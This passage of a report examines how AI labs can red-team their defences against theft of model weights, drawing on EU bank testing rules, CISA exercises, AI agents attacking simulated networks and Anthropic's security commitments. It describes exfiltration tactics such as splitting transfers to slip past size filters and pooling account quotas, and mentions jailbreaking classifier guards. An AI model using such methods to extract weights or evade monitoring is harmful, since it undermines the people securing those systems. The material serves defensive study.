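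A lab should record who knew about the exercise and from what date. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a quick response was normal or whether someone had hinted at the exercise.

### The first foothold and the path inside

The testers can try to break in from outside, or the control team can give them a place to start. Because a hired team has limited time, EU rules allow leg-ups, which are information or access that the control team provides when the testers are stuck. The test plan lists likely leg-ups with deadlines. For example, testers who have not got into the network by the fifth week might receive an ordinary employee's account and continue from there. The ECB does not allow a leg-up that hands over the flag or switches off a security control.

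The testers log every advantage they are given, because the result means little without that log. "The testers reached the weights" sounds as if an outsider could do the same, even if the testers started with an administrator's account.

The testers then move from the foothold through accounts and permissions towards the flag. Frank (2026), in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, suggests that boards should ask how many dangerous paths to their most important assets they have eliminated. Frank co-founded SpecterOps, a security firm that is in one of OpenAI's partner programmes and develops tools for mapping such paths, so the firm has a commercial interest in this measure.

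The number of closed paths is useful to record but easy to inflate. Hundreds of paths may run through one badly set permission, so a lab can claim to have closed them all by correcting it. Because a thief needs only one open path, the lab should also count the known paths that remain and say which parts of the network the count covers. EU reports must list the routes that failed as well as those that worked, so readers can see what the testers tried.

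### The weight interface and the way out

At a lab, the testers' path ends at the interface that gives access to the model weights. They use the access rights they have collected to check whether the interface releases more than the account's owner needs. Then they try to move a harmless file out of the building or the network. The file must be of realistic size, because a tiny one might not trigger alarms that would catch a large transfer. The testers record how much data left, by which route, and when anyone noticed.

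One possible defence is to limit how much data can leave the systems that have access to the weights. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and hardly a burden on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. Much depends on where the lab sets the limit.

Suppose the new model at Tarnfield, the imaginary lab, takes up 1,000 GB, with each weight stored as a 16-bit number. Rounding the weights to 4 bits shrinks the model to 250 GB but lowers its quality somewhat. Assume also that a quarter of this smaller version, 62.5 GB, would be useful to a thief. That is pessimistic, because the thief would have to reconstruct the rest, but a cautious lab might plan for it. Tarnfield lets each researcher take out 1 GB a month.

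| Limit | Most that can leave | Time for 62.5 GB | Time for 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a month per account, thief has one account | 1 GB a month | About 62 months | Almost 21 years |
| 1 GB a month per account, thief has fifty accounts | 50 GB a month | About five weeks | 5 months |
| 10 GB a year for all accounts together | 10 GB a year | Over six years | 25 years |

If Tarnfield gives its testers one researcher's account, they will correctly find that the quota works, because a thief with that account would need more than five years to take the model, which would be out of date by then. But they will miss that nobody adds up the transfers from all the accounts. An intruder who controls the login system can use all fifty quotas at once. In a twelve-week exercise, one account could move about 3 GB and fifty accounts almost 140 GB, more than twice what the thief needs. The testers therefore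 need either several accounts or permission to examine how the system counts the total.

The overall cap in the last row equals 1% of the model's original size per year. It removes the advantage of having many accounts if it counts every exit and every copy of the weights, but it also restricts researchers much more. Fifty people sharing 10 GB a year get 200 MB each, or about 17 MB a month instead of 1 GB. That may be enough for someone who needs text answers and graphs but far too little for someone who studies recordings of the model's internal activity. Some of the disagreement among RAND's experts may come from picturing different kinds of research. Before setting the cap, Tarnfield could measure how much data its researchers take out in an ordinary month.

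### The defenders' response

If someone in the blue team notices the testers, the control team finds out and keeps the reaction from escalating. It then proposes to the test manager how the exercise can continue in secret. The discovery of a real intruder by the blue team during the test is one of the ECB's grounds for suspending it.

Two measurements are particularly useful at this stage. Time to detection runs from a tester's action until a defender recognises it as suspicious. Time to containment runs from that recognition until the testers have lost their access. EU rules do not explicitly require either figure. But the testers keep a log, and the defenders must list each action they detected with the matching log entries, so anyone with both reports can calculate time to detection.

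The average detection time can make the defenders' performance look better than it was because it leaves out the steps they missed. If testers take ten steps and the defenders notice two of them, each after an hour, the lab can truthfully report an average of one hour. It should also report how many steps were missed. Containment is harder to measure because the control team may step in before the defenders have finished, so a lab that reports a containment time should say who ended the intrusion.

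If the defenders catch the testers so clearly that secrecy is no longer possible, both sides can, as a last resort, continue openly in what the industry calls purple teaming. In one version, which the European Commission calls "catch-and-release", the defenders let the testers carry on after detecting them. The weeks spent working openly count towards the twelve-week minimum, so a "twelve-week test" may have been a surprise for only part of that time. The summary for the authority has to mention this, but a lab's press release doesn't have to.

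### Report, repair and retest

The testers have four weeks after the attack to deliver their report, which lists the flags they reached and missed, the leg-ups they received and the cause of each successful attack. The defenders then write their own account. Both teams go through the attack together, step by step, and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. Some weaknesses only become clear at this point, for example that an alarm went off and nobody looked at it.

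The testers also have to clean up by deleting the passwords they collected and removing the tools they installed. They must also plan for backups made during the test, which may contain one of their tools. Restoring such a backup a year later would put the tool back.

For every finding, the bank draws up a repair plan that lists the cause, remedy, person responsible, expected date and risk of doing nothing. The authority then certifies that the test followed the rules. The ECB describes a test as a snapshot with no pass or fail, so the certificate does not mean that the bank is secure. The reports are highly sensitive, and the rules do not require the bank to publish them.

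The EU procedure requires a plan for repairs but, surprisingly, no second attack to confirm that they work. The next compulsory test may be three years away and use different scenarios. Frank advises security leaders to check that fixes hold. A lab could do this with little extra work by asking the testers to repeat each successful route and counting a repair as confirmed only when the route fails.

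Repeating the original steps is not enough to confirm a repair. Tarnfield's testers once found a key in a script and used it to reach the scheduler. If Tarnfield deletes the key from the script, those steps will fail, and the lab might mark the repair as confirmed. But if the key still works and someone has saved another copy elsewhere, an intruder could use that copy to reach the scheduler. Tarnfield should therefore cancel the key, and the testers should try variations on the original steps.

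### Inside or outside testers, with or without warning

EU rules favour outside testers. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. A bank needs the authority's approval to use its own staff, who must have worked there for a year. It must still hire outsiders for at least every third test. A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as internal. According to the ECB, banks that it classes as significant cannot use internal testers at all. The threat intelligence must always come from outside.

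The European Central Bank's main argument for using outside testers is that they bring a fresh perspective to the bank being tested. Employees know which alarms their bank has, and it's hard for them to attack as if they didn't. A lab's own team, however, can test every week and knows which systems break easily. Using its own team also means the lab doesn't have to explain to outsiders how it protects its weights.

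| Choice | Cost | Access | Independence | Risk to live systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside team | Salaries all year, little extra per test | Knows the systems and often the alarms | Weak, since it reports to the employer it tests | Lower, because it knows what is fragile |
| Outside team | A fee for each test and months of contracting | Needs documents, accounts or leg-ups | Stronger, though the lab chooses and pays it | Higher unless the lab briefs it well |
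| Announced test | Lower, with no secrecy to organise | Easy, since staff can help | Defenders can prepare and so influence the result | Lower, because defenders can help at once if something breaks |
| Unannounced test | Higher, with a control team and regular secret meetings | Only through the control team | Defenders cannot prepare | Higher, because defenders may shut down systems in earnest |

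In an unannounced test, defenders can cause damage because they think the attack is real. The Commission tells banks to plan for the chance that the blue team will interrupt critical work or corrupt data while responding. At a lab, a defender might disconnect a server in the middle of a training run.

Announced tests by a lab's own staff are probably the best value for finding and repairing flaws quickly, and they also suit retesting repairs. They are poor evidence that the lab would notice a thief. To check that, the lab needs an unannounced test, preferably by outsiders. Internal and outside testers can also work together. The ECB recommends that a bank using its own testers bring in at least an experienced outside test manager, who can question their assumptions and train them.

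An outside firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on its client, or to accept a scope that it knows is too narrow, so hiring one does not by itself make a test independent. In the EU, the authority checks the testers' qualifications and the scope, and a bank may not sign with a firm that the authority considers unsuitable, whereas a lab chooses the testers and sets the scope on its own.

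## Experiments and published exercises: how much testers find

When a red team fails to reach a lab's weights, either no usable path existed or the testers missed it, and readers can't tell which from the testers' report alone. Tests with public designs and results give some idea of how likely a miss is. Their targets were a US federal agency, operators of critical infrastructure, a university and simulated companies. None was a frontier lab, so the success rates do not transfer directly to one.

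### Months inside without an alarm

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can attack the networks of federal agencies without warning, and it also tests infrastructure operators on request. In 2024 it published a detailed account of one exercise of each kind.

| | Federal agency | Infrastructure operator |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About eight months, including three of open work with the defenders | About three months |
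| Starting access | None | None |
| Way in | An unpatched web server and, separately, a deceptive email | A program left on a web server after earlier testing |
| Reached | The whole Windows network, highly sensitive servers, a partner organisation | The whole Windows network, several sensitive business systems |
| Defenders' response | Almost none until the testers identified themselves in the fifth month | Strong on Linux machines after a tip from CISA, very weak on Windows |

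At the federal agency, the web server gave the testers access only to a separate group of machines. From the workstation of the employee who fell for the email, however, they found a file of passwords that a former colleague had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts had kept the same passwords for over eight years. With these passwords, CISA worked its way to control of the whole Windows network and then into another federal body whose network had a trusted connection to the agency's.

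The intrusion left signs. Security software caught several of the testers' tools, but staff did not check its alerts every day. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd traffic but never told the security team. A bug in one of the testers' programs produced 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. At that rate, a thief could remove the 62.5 GB of useful weights from Tarnfield, the imaginary lab, in eight afternoons.

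The agency's defenders were used to catching an internal red team with its own particular methods. CISA used different ones and got past nearly all of their alarms. A lab whose own staff attack the network every week may likewise be training its defenders to recognise mainly the methods those staff use.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the exercise at the infrastructure operator. The testers first sent phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the testers' malicious programs, but a technical control blocked the attack. The testers then found a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a server. It was probably left over from the operator's scheme for outsiders to report flaws. The testers used it to get in, and about two weeks later they controlled a central server of the Windows network. They never found a path to the industrial equipment.

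The defenders did better here, but they had help. CISA considered the web shell dangerous enough to report immediately, and the defenders then pursued the testers until they had access to only four machines. The testers and their contacts at the operator then told the defenders to watch without intervening. Nobody knows whether the defenders would have noticed anything without CISA's report, or whether they would have ended the intrusion if they had continued.

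Later the testers tried to provoke a response. They attempted to send out 1 GB of mock data, and a filter probably blocked it. When they sent it again in 100 MB pieces, it got through, and the operator didn't block the receiving address until hours later. A filter that checks only the size of each transfer has the same weakness as Tarnfield's quotas, since neither adds up the total.

After both exercises, CISA advised using several layers of defence, putting barriers between parts of the network, and setting alarms for unusual behaviour instead of relying on lists of known attack tools. The operator's security staff had already reported the outdated software behind the break-in, but management had accepted the risk.

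An earlier exercise makes it harder to blame these results on careless organisations. CISA (2023) described its target, a large infrastructure operator, as having mature defences, but the operator never detected the testers, even when they tried to trigger a response. CISA also reported that a second login check kept the testers out of one sensitive system. They ran out of time before completing a workable plan to enter another, so the exercise did not show that that one was secure.

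CISA decides which exercises to publish and may prefer the most instructive ones, so these cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But it says that in most of its exercises it is not unusual for testers to reach the directory that controls a Windows network, and that defenders who can secure and monitor that directory quickly are rare.

### Ten professionals on one network

Measuring how much a team misses requires several testers to attack the same network. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each received a student-level account and $2,000 for up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also ran several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model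 sends helper models to several targets at once and another component checks their reports before submission. This was a penetration test because the testers had to collect flaws rather than reach a chosen asset.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | False | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 | $2,000 each |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 2 | $59 an hour |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 5 | $18 an hour |

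The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine professionals, on a score that rewards serious and technically difficult finds. The price of $18 an hour that appears near this result in the paper's summary is for a different version, which beat only five of the ten professionals. The mixed version cost almost as much as the $60 an hour that the researchers give for a professional. They based that figure on an average salary, but they paid the testers in the study about $200 an hour. Agents therefore look cheaper compared with an outside firm than with a lab's own staff.

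The false reports had simple causes. For example, ARTEMIS reported logging in with default passwords because the server answered "OK", when the server was only sending it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a way to take over Windows machines that eight of the ten people found. But it broke into an old server that the people had given up on because their browsers wouldn't open its page. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was working out where to look.

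The professionals each made between 3 and 13 valid reports. Together, their 69 valid reports covered 49 different flaws. Eight people found one of these flaws and six found another. The remaining 55 reports covered the other 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws had only one finder. On average, each professional found about one in seven of the 49 flaws.

All ten testers in the study found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a machine, so any one of them was enough to show that an intruder could get into this network. But even together they probably didn't find every way in, and no single tester came close. A lab that hires one team and fixes everything in its report may therefore still have a network that intruders can enter.

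Several conditions limit the comparison. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for work that usually takes one or two weeks, and more time might have made the testers' results more similar. The researchers designed ARTEMIS and the scoring system, and the models they used date from 2025.

### Estimating what nobody found

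A lab that hires two teams to work separately can make a rough estimate of the flaws that both missed:

total flaws = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / shared finds

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws at Tarnfield, another finds 10, and 4 are the same. The second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws in the network, there are 30 in total. Together the teams have found 18 different flaws (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves 12 that nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

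The numbers are so small that one more shared find would lower the estimate from 30 to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the second team is no more likely to find the first team's flaws than any others. Teams with the same training and tools tend to find the same flaws. Suppose Tarnfield has 50 flaws, and both teams depend on a scanner that can detect only 20 of them. If the first team finds 12 of those 20 and the second finds 10, about 6 will overlap by chance. The formula then gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which counts only the flaws the scanner can detect and leaves out the other 30.

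The same error occurs with the university data. For each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten professionals, the number of flaws one person found is multiplied by the number the other found. Dividing the sum of these products by the total number of finds the pairs shared gives an estimate of at most 41 flaws, but the ten people actually found 49. The two flaws that many people found account for most of the overlap and lower the estimate.

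A lab should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum and choose a second team that works differently from the first. Pairing people with an AI agent may help, since Lin and colleagues found that each caught flaws the other missed. The teams must not divide the network between them, because they would then find few of the same flaws however many there were, and the estimate would be too high. The formula gives no estimate if both teams find nothing, because it then divides zero by zero.

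### The same attack, ten times over

In a simulated network, researchers can repeat an attack under identical conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all the steps.

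Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported 2 of 10.

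Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so part of the rise from three to six may be luck. But a single failed attack proves little, because an attacker that succeeds three times in ten will fail a one-off test 70% of the time. If attempts are independent, a lab would need nine of them to bring the chance of missing such an attacker below 5%.

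The Last Ones is a much easier target than a defended company. AISI built an attack route into it, and the model starts with access to the network. The target has no defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The results show that a model can carry out a long attack, but not whether it could do so unnoticed.

### A hardened network with an unknown way in

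AISI's later test removed some of these advantages. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI named the network Zero Energy and built it with help from SpecterOps, the security firm Frank co-founded. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on the machines. AISI did not plant a route through it. The models had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section.

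Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists a median time and cost per run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

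GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, a network that two newer models could break into every time. A tester who used only the older model would have seen no successful break-in, and more runs might not have changed that. Repeating a test reduces the role of luck, but runs of the same model are likely to miss the same weaknesses, just as two teams using the same scanner do.

The builders misconfigured the router, which let the new models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to correct this and to test outside and inside starting points separately. Until then, nobody can say how the models would have done from the intended starting point. Real attackers also look for errors like this one. The error remained even though the network took five months to design, build and secure,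 and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

Zero Energy still lacks important parts of a defended company. Nobody monitored or responded to alerts, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

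The biggest gap is the lack of defenders. A good security team might well catch an agent that experiments on its network for 15 hours. But CISA's human testers spent five months inside a federal agency without provoking a proper response, so a security team is not enough unless someone has tested whether it notices intruders.

### Cheap attackers on both sides

Agents are cheap enough that a lab can attack its own network far more often, for example after every major change. It can also use them to test each layer of defence separately, as RAND recommends. At $168 a run, ten attacks on each of the eight layers in SL5 would cost about $13,000, assuming each layer costs no more to attack than AISI's network.

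That sum excludes staff time. Somebody has to check the agent's reports, and almost half of the reports from the cheaper version of ARTEMIS were false. On live systems, somebody also has to watch the agent. Lin and colleagues had a researcher observe every run, ready to stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. None of the agents in these tests telephoned a help desk, bribed an employee or entered a building, so a lab still needs human testers for those methods of attack.

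AI agents make hacking cheaper for attackers too. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused hacking exercises from an earlier RAND study, in which people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work had almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each exercise in under an hour using publicly available models, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The exercises had no active defenders, and the researchers say future tests need them.

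Safeguards on commercial models still hinder attackers, but attackers can download an open-weight model's weights and often remove its safeguards. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI measured this gap before the Astra results and does not know whether it will stay that small. If it does, a lab has only months after an ability first appears in a closed model before people can use it without restrictions.

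This weakens RAND's 2024 scale of attackers, which links skill to money. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy fits within the time and budget of OC1, the class of hobbyist hackers, although hobbyists could not get a version of the model without its safeguards. Once they have a comparable model, a test based on the old description of a hobbyist will be too easy. A lab that publishes a clean result from an automated test should therefore name the model, the date and the number of attempts, and repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

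## What developers have promised and what the law asks of them

EU law requires large banks to run red-team exercises supervised by a public authority, whereas AI labs mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the protections a model needs at each level of capability, including some against theft. Legislators have begun to add legal requirements.

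A developer's promise or legal duty to attack its own systems is evidence that someone intended the testing to happen, but not that anyone did it. If a lab says nothing about testing, that is not evidence that it doesn't test. On the six-grade scale, a developer can get no higher than the third grade based on wording alone, and that grade requires a specific promise.

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so outsiders can follow how the company's promise changed. The policy's wording does not show what other developers have promised.

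### 2023: a dedicated red team

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASL), sets of protections for increasingly dangerous models. They are different from RAND's similarly named security levels. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, needed ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would make theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and costly for states.

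Anthropic's measures for ASL-3 included a "dedicated, resourced security red team with ongoing access to design and code", which had to support testing for insider threats. Anthropic based its list on RAND's then-unpublished study of model weights. The clause resembles what RAND later required at SL3, except that RAND requires an outside team and Anthropic did not specify who would employ the testers. The clause also did not specify how many exercises to run or mention publishing the results.

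In the same policy, Anthropic said it would not deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe, and it contrasted this with merely promising to perform red-teaming. For its own network, it promised only to have a red team, and no decision depended on whether that team reached the model weights.

The promise still had some force, because Anthropic also committed to pausing the development of more capable models if it could not put the required measures in place. But Anthropic never had to keep the promise, because it replaced the wording in October 2024, before it released its first model under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The clause therefore does not show that Anthropic had a dedicated red team in 2023 or 2024, and if it had none, it did not break the promise.

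Anthropic had also promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND's study appeared. RAND published the study in May 2024. Anthropic still had not published the list when it rewrote its policy five months later.

### 2024: independent testers, fewer details

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October. The company later reprinted the policy's ASL-3 security standard, with a small revision, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Testing was now part of audits. Anthropic had to "develop plans" to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. Anthropic expected the audits to include "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing with expert red-teamers", who should be well known in the industry and have done well in competitions.

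The new clause improved on the old one by making the testers independent and their scope broad. But it no longer gave them access to design and code, and it dropped the explicit focus on insiders. "Must" became "we expect", and "ongoing" became "periodic", which could mean every month or every five years. Success in competitions is also an odd qualification to single out, because it shows that someone can find flaws quickly but not that they can stay unnoticed in a company's network for three months. EU rules for banks call for years of experience and references instead.

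The 2024 standard was much clearer about which attackers Anthropic had to keep out:

- It covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and employees, as well as state programmes that attack many targets with standard techniques.
- It left out state programmes that single out Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

Anthropic left these attackers out because it believed a stolen ASL-3 model would not greatly increase the harm they could already do, and it expected further testing to confirm this. A red team can now take its assignment from the standard. If a team imitating a criminal gang fails to steal the weights, Anthropic has some evidence that it meets the standard, but no evidence about whether it could stop a state that specifically targets its weights.

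On the same day, Anthropic posted a more detailed list of plans on a web page that also records changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to have a range of outside red teams and penetration testers simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and attacks through compromised software suppliers. It also planned physical red-teaming of its premises. This is Anthropic's most specific public description of what its testers would do, but it labelled the plans non-binding. It also said that many of the measures were already in place but didn't specify which, so the item on red-teaming could describe a plan or current practice.

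### 2025: which employees count as attackers

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised a footnote in the standard to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised footnote counts employees as sophisticated if they can use the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. Employees who can do neither are "basic" insiders, and the standard still covers them.

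At Tarnfield, the imaginary lab, the standard would cover an attack by a disloyal accountant but not one by the engineer who runs the training jobs. It would still cover an attack by an outside criminal who took over the engineer's account, so Tarnfield's original exercise, which began with a call to the help desk, would test the standard. An exercise that began with the engineer's own login and her knowledge of the system would test more than the standard requires, although RAND calls for something like it at SL3.

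Leaving out the people closest to the weights makes the standard easier to meet. Anthropic's argument about states does not apply well to these insiders, because an engineer could copy the weights and sell them to a buyer who does need the model's help. The company promised to strengthen protection against such insiders as it prepared for higher safety levels.

Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 and published its report on the measures. In it, the company said it had run exercises before and promised to keep working regularly with penetration testers and security red-teamers, and to bring in outside experts more often. It also requires partners that run its models on their own systems to have equivalent controls, including penetration testing, though the partner may choose a narrow scope.

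### 2026: plans and recommendations

Anthropic completely rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, as version 3.0. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic attributes this split to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

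Red-teaming appears several times in the table of company plans, but always in connection with models. Anthropic will use it to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and to test its methods for checking models for hidden bad behaviour. The table lists "a number of noteworthy security controls" against theft. It adds experimental projects aimed at much stronger security, and central monitoring of Anthropic's AI development, for models that can automate AI research. None of these entries mentions attacking Anthropic's own systems. The security controls belong to the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve. The 2025 measures included red-team exercises and penetration tests, so the promise arguably covers them too. However, Anthropic may change the specifics as long as the measures remain equally robust, and it decides for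 itself whether they do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. Once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research, it recommends that developers have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which includes tests that start at the server holding the weights. For automated research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, a group its 2025 footnote had left out. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

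Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which must describe its security measures and discuss how effective those measures are. A report could therefore include red-team results, though general remarks could also satisfy this requirement. Anthropic may remove details that would help attackers, but it must disclose that it has done so.

Three arrangements make it harder for Anthropic to publish something false. At least 200 employees receive the full report, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and an outside firm checks once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether the measures work. In some cases, outside reviewers must also comment on a Risk Report. Anthropic selects them for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, so they may not notice that a network test had too narrow a scope.

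### A red-teaming goal about the model

Alongside the policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates. In February 2026, the roadmap included "World-class internal red-teaming", due by January 2027. Readers could easily take this for a plan to attack the company's network, because the description mentions testing "our systems" and staying ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams.

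According to the full text in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the aim was to find jailbreaks of classifier guards, programs that block dangerous questions and answers, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic (2026) updated the roadmap in May, it listed the goal under "Safeguards", separately from its "Security" goals.

Anthropic reports that it reached the goal on 6 October. It built an automated system and compared it with people who had taken part in its bug bounties between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and equalled it once. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic set this test and judged the result itself. The result is a considerable achievement in model red-teaming, but the test did not examine whether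 a thief could reach the weights.

The goal most relevant to theft is "Leveling up across the board", under which Anthropic (2026) aims to complete, by July 2027, a strong majority of a list of security improvements that protect the weights and training of models. In October it added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. A lab can complete such a list and still have an open attack path, such as a forgotten script or an old account that nobody thought to include. Another goal, due by January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. An unannounced exercise would be a good way to test whether that system detects an intruder.

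The table shows what Anthropic has written about attacking its own systems.

| Date and text | Wording | Who tests | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, policy 1.0 | "dedicated, resourced security red team with ongoing access to design and code" | A dedicated team, employer not stated | Ongoing | Not stated |
| October 2024, non-binding plans | "Partner with a diverse range of external red team and penetration testing experts" | Outside experts | Not stated | Not stated |
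| May 2025, policy 2.2 | "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing with expert red-teamers" | Independent, well-known experts | Periodically | Management |
| May 2025, ASL-3 report | "regularly engaging with world-class penetration testers and security red teamers" | Specialist testers | Regularly | Not stated |
| July 2026, policy 3.4, company plans | "a number of noteworthy security controls" | Not stated | Not stated | Public updates on the controls in Risk Reports, with redactions |

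### Fixed or flexible wording

The main argument for flexible wording is that nobody knows yet which protections will matter most. A company that had to follow a list from 2023 might spend money on measures that have become useless and neglect better ones. Attacks have changed quickly enough to make this a real concern. For example, AI agents broke into AISI's hardened test network.

Fixed rules can also make the work worse. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The 2024 security standard was less specific than the 2023 list about methods but more specific about which attackers those methods had to stop, which is arguably more important to fix in advance.

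The case against Anthropic's new policy is mostly about trust. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a plan of action and not a set of commitments. In his view, the old safety levels were meant to force Anthropic to do something burdensome or admit that it had not. The new version requires a strong argument that Anthropic's models are safe, but Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong. Zvi sympathises with the difficulty of drawing every line in advance, but he concludes that a policy this flexible requires readers to trust the company completely, and he doubts that they should trust every other developer as much.

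The missed deadline also supports his side. Outsiders could tell that a three-day delay was a breach only because Anthropic had named a number, whereas a promise of "periodic" testing would have set no deadline.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it failed to put the ASL-3 measures in place. The roadmap goals, by contrast, are not hard commitments, and Anthropic has to say publicly if it misses one. Anthropic believes public goals still push its departments to work together, and it promises to try not to lower a goal just because it proves difficult.

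One security project shows how this works in practice. Anthropic set a goal of building a small-scale version of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on improving its existing defences. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on the physical controls. These decisions may have been sensible, and Anthropic's archive lets anyone trace them, but the company itself set the goal, changed the date, left out part of the work and judged the project complete.

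The two sides are easier to reconcile for red-team exercises than they seem, because a lab can fix how often it tests, for how long, with whom and against which class of attacker, while leaving the methods open. EU rules for banks do this. Uncertainty about future technology is a good reason to leave techniques out of a policy but not to leave out dates, since Anthropic doesn't need to predict that technology to promise that an outside team will spend twelve weeks a year trying to reach its weights.

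### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test those models with simulated attacks. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity, but the Act does not specify how a company should check its network.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers covered by Article 55 of the EU AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs describe the chapter as one way of complying with part of the Act.

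ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists three ways in which the chapter asks companies to check that their protections work:

- Independent outsiders regularly review the company's security.
- Red teams frequently test who can get into the network and the buildings, and look for gaps.
- Competitive bug bounties test the network's software.

This is clearly security red-teaming, because prompting a model can't test access to a building. But "frequent" is as hard to enforce as Anthropic's "periodic", and unlike in banking, no authority supervises each test. A developer could meet the Code's wording by often running short exercises with its own staff, announced in advance.

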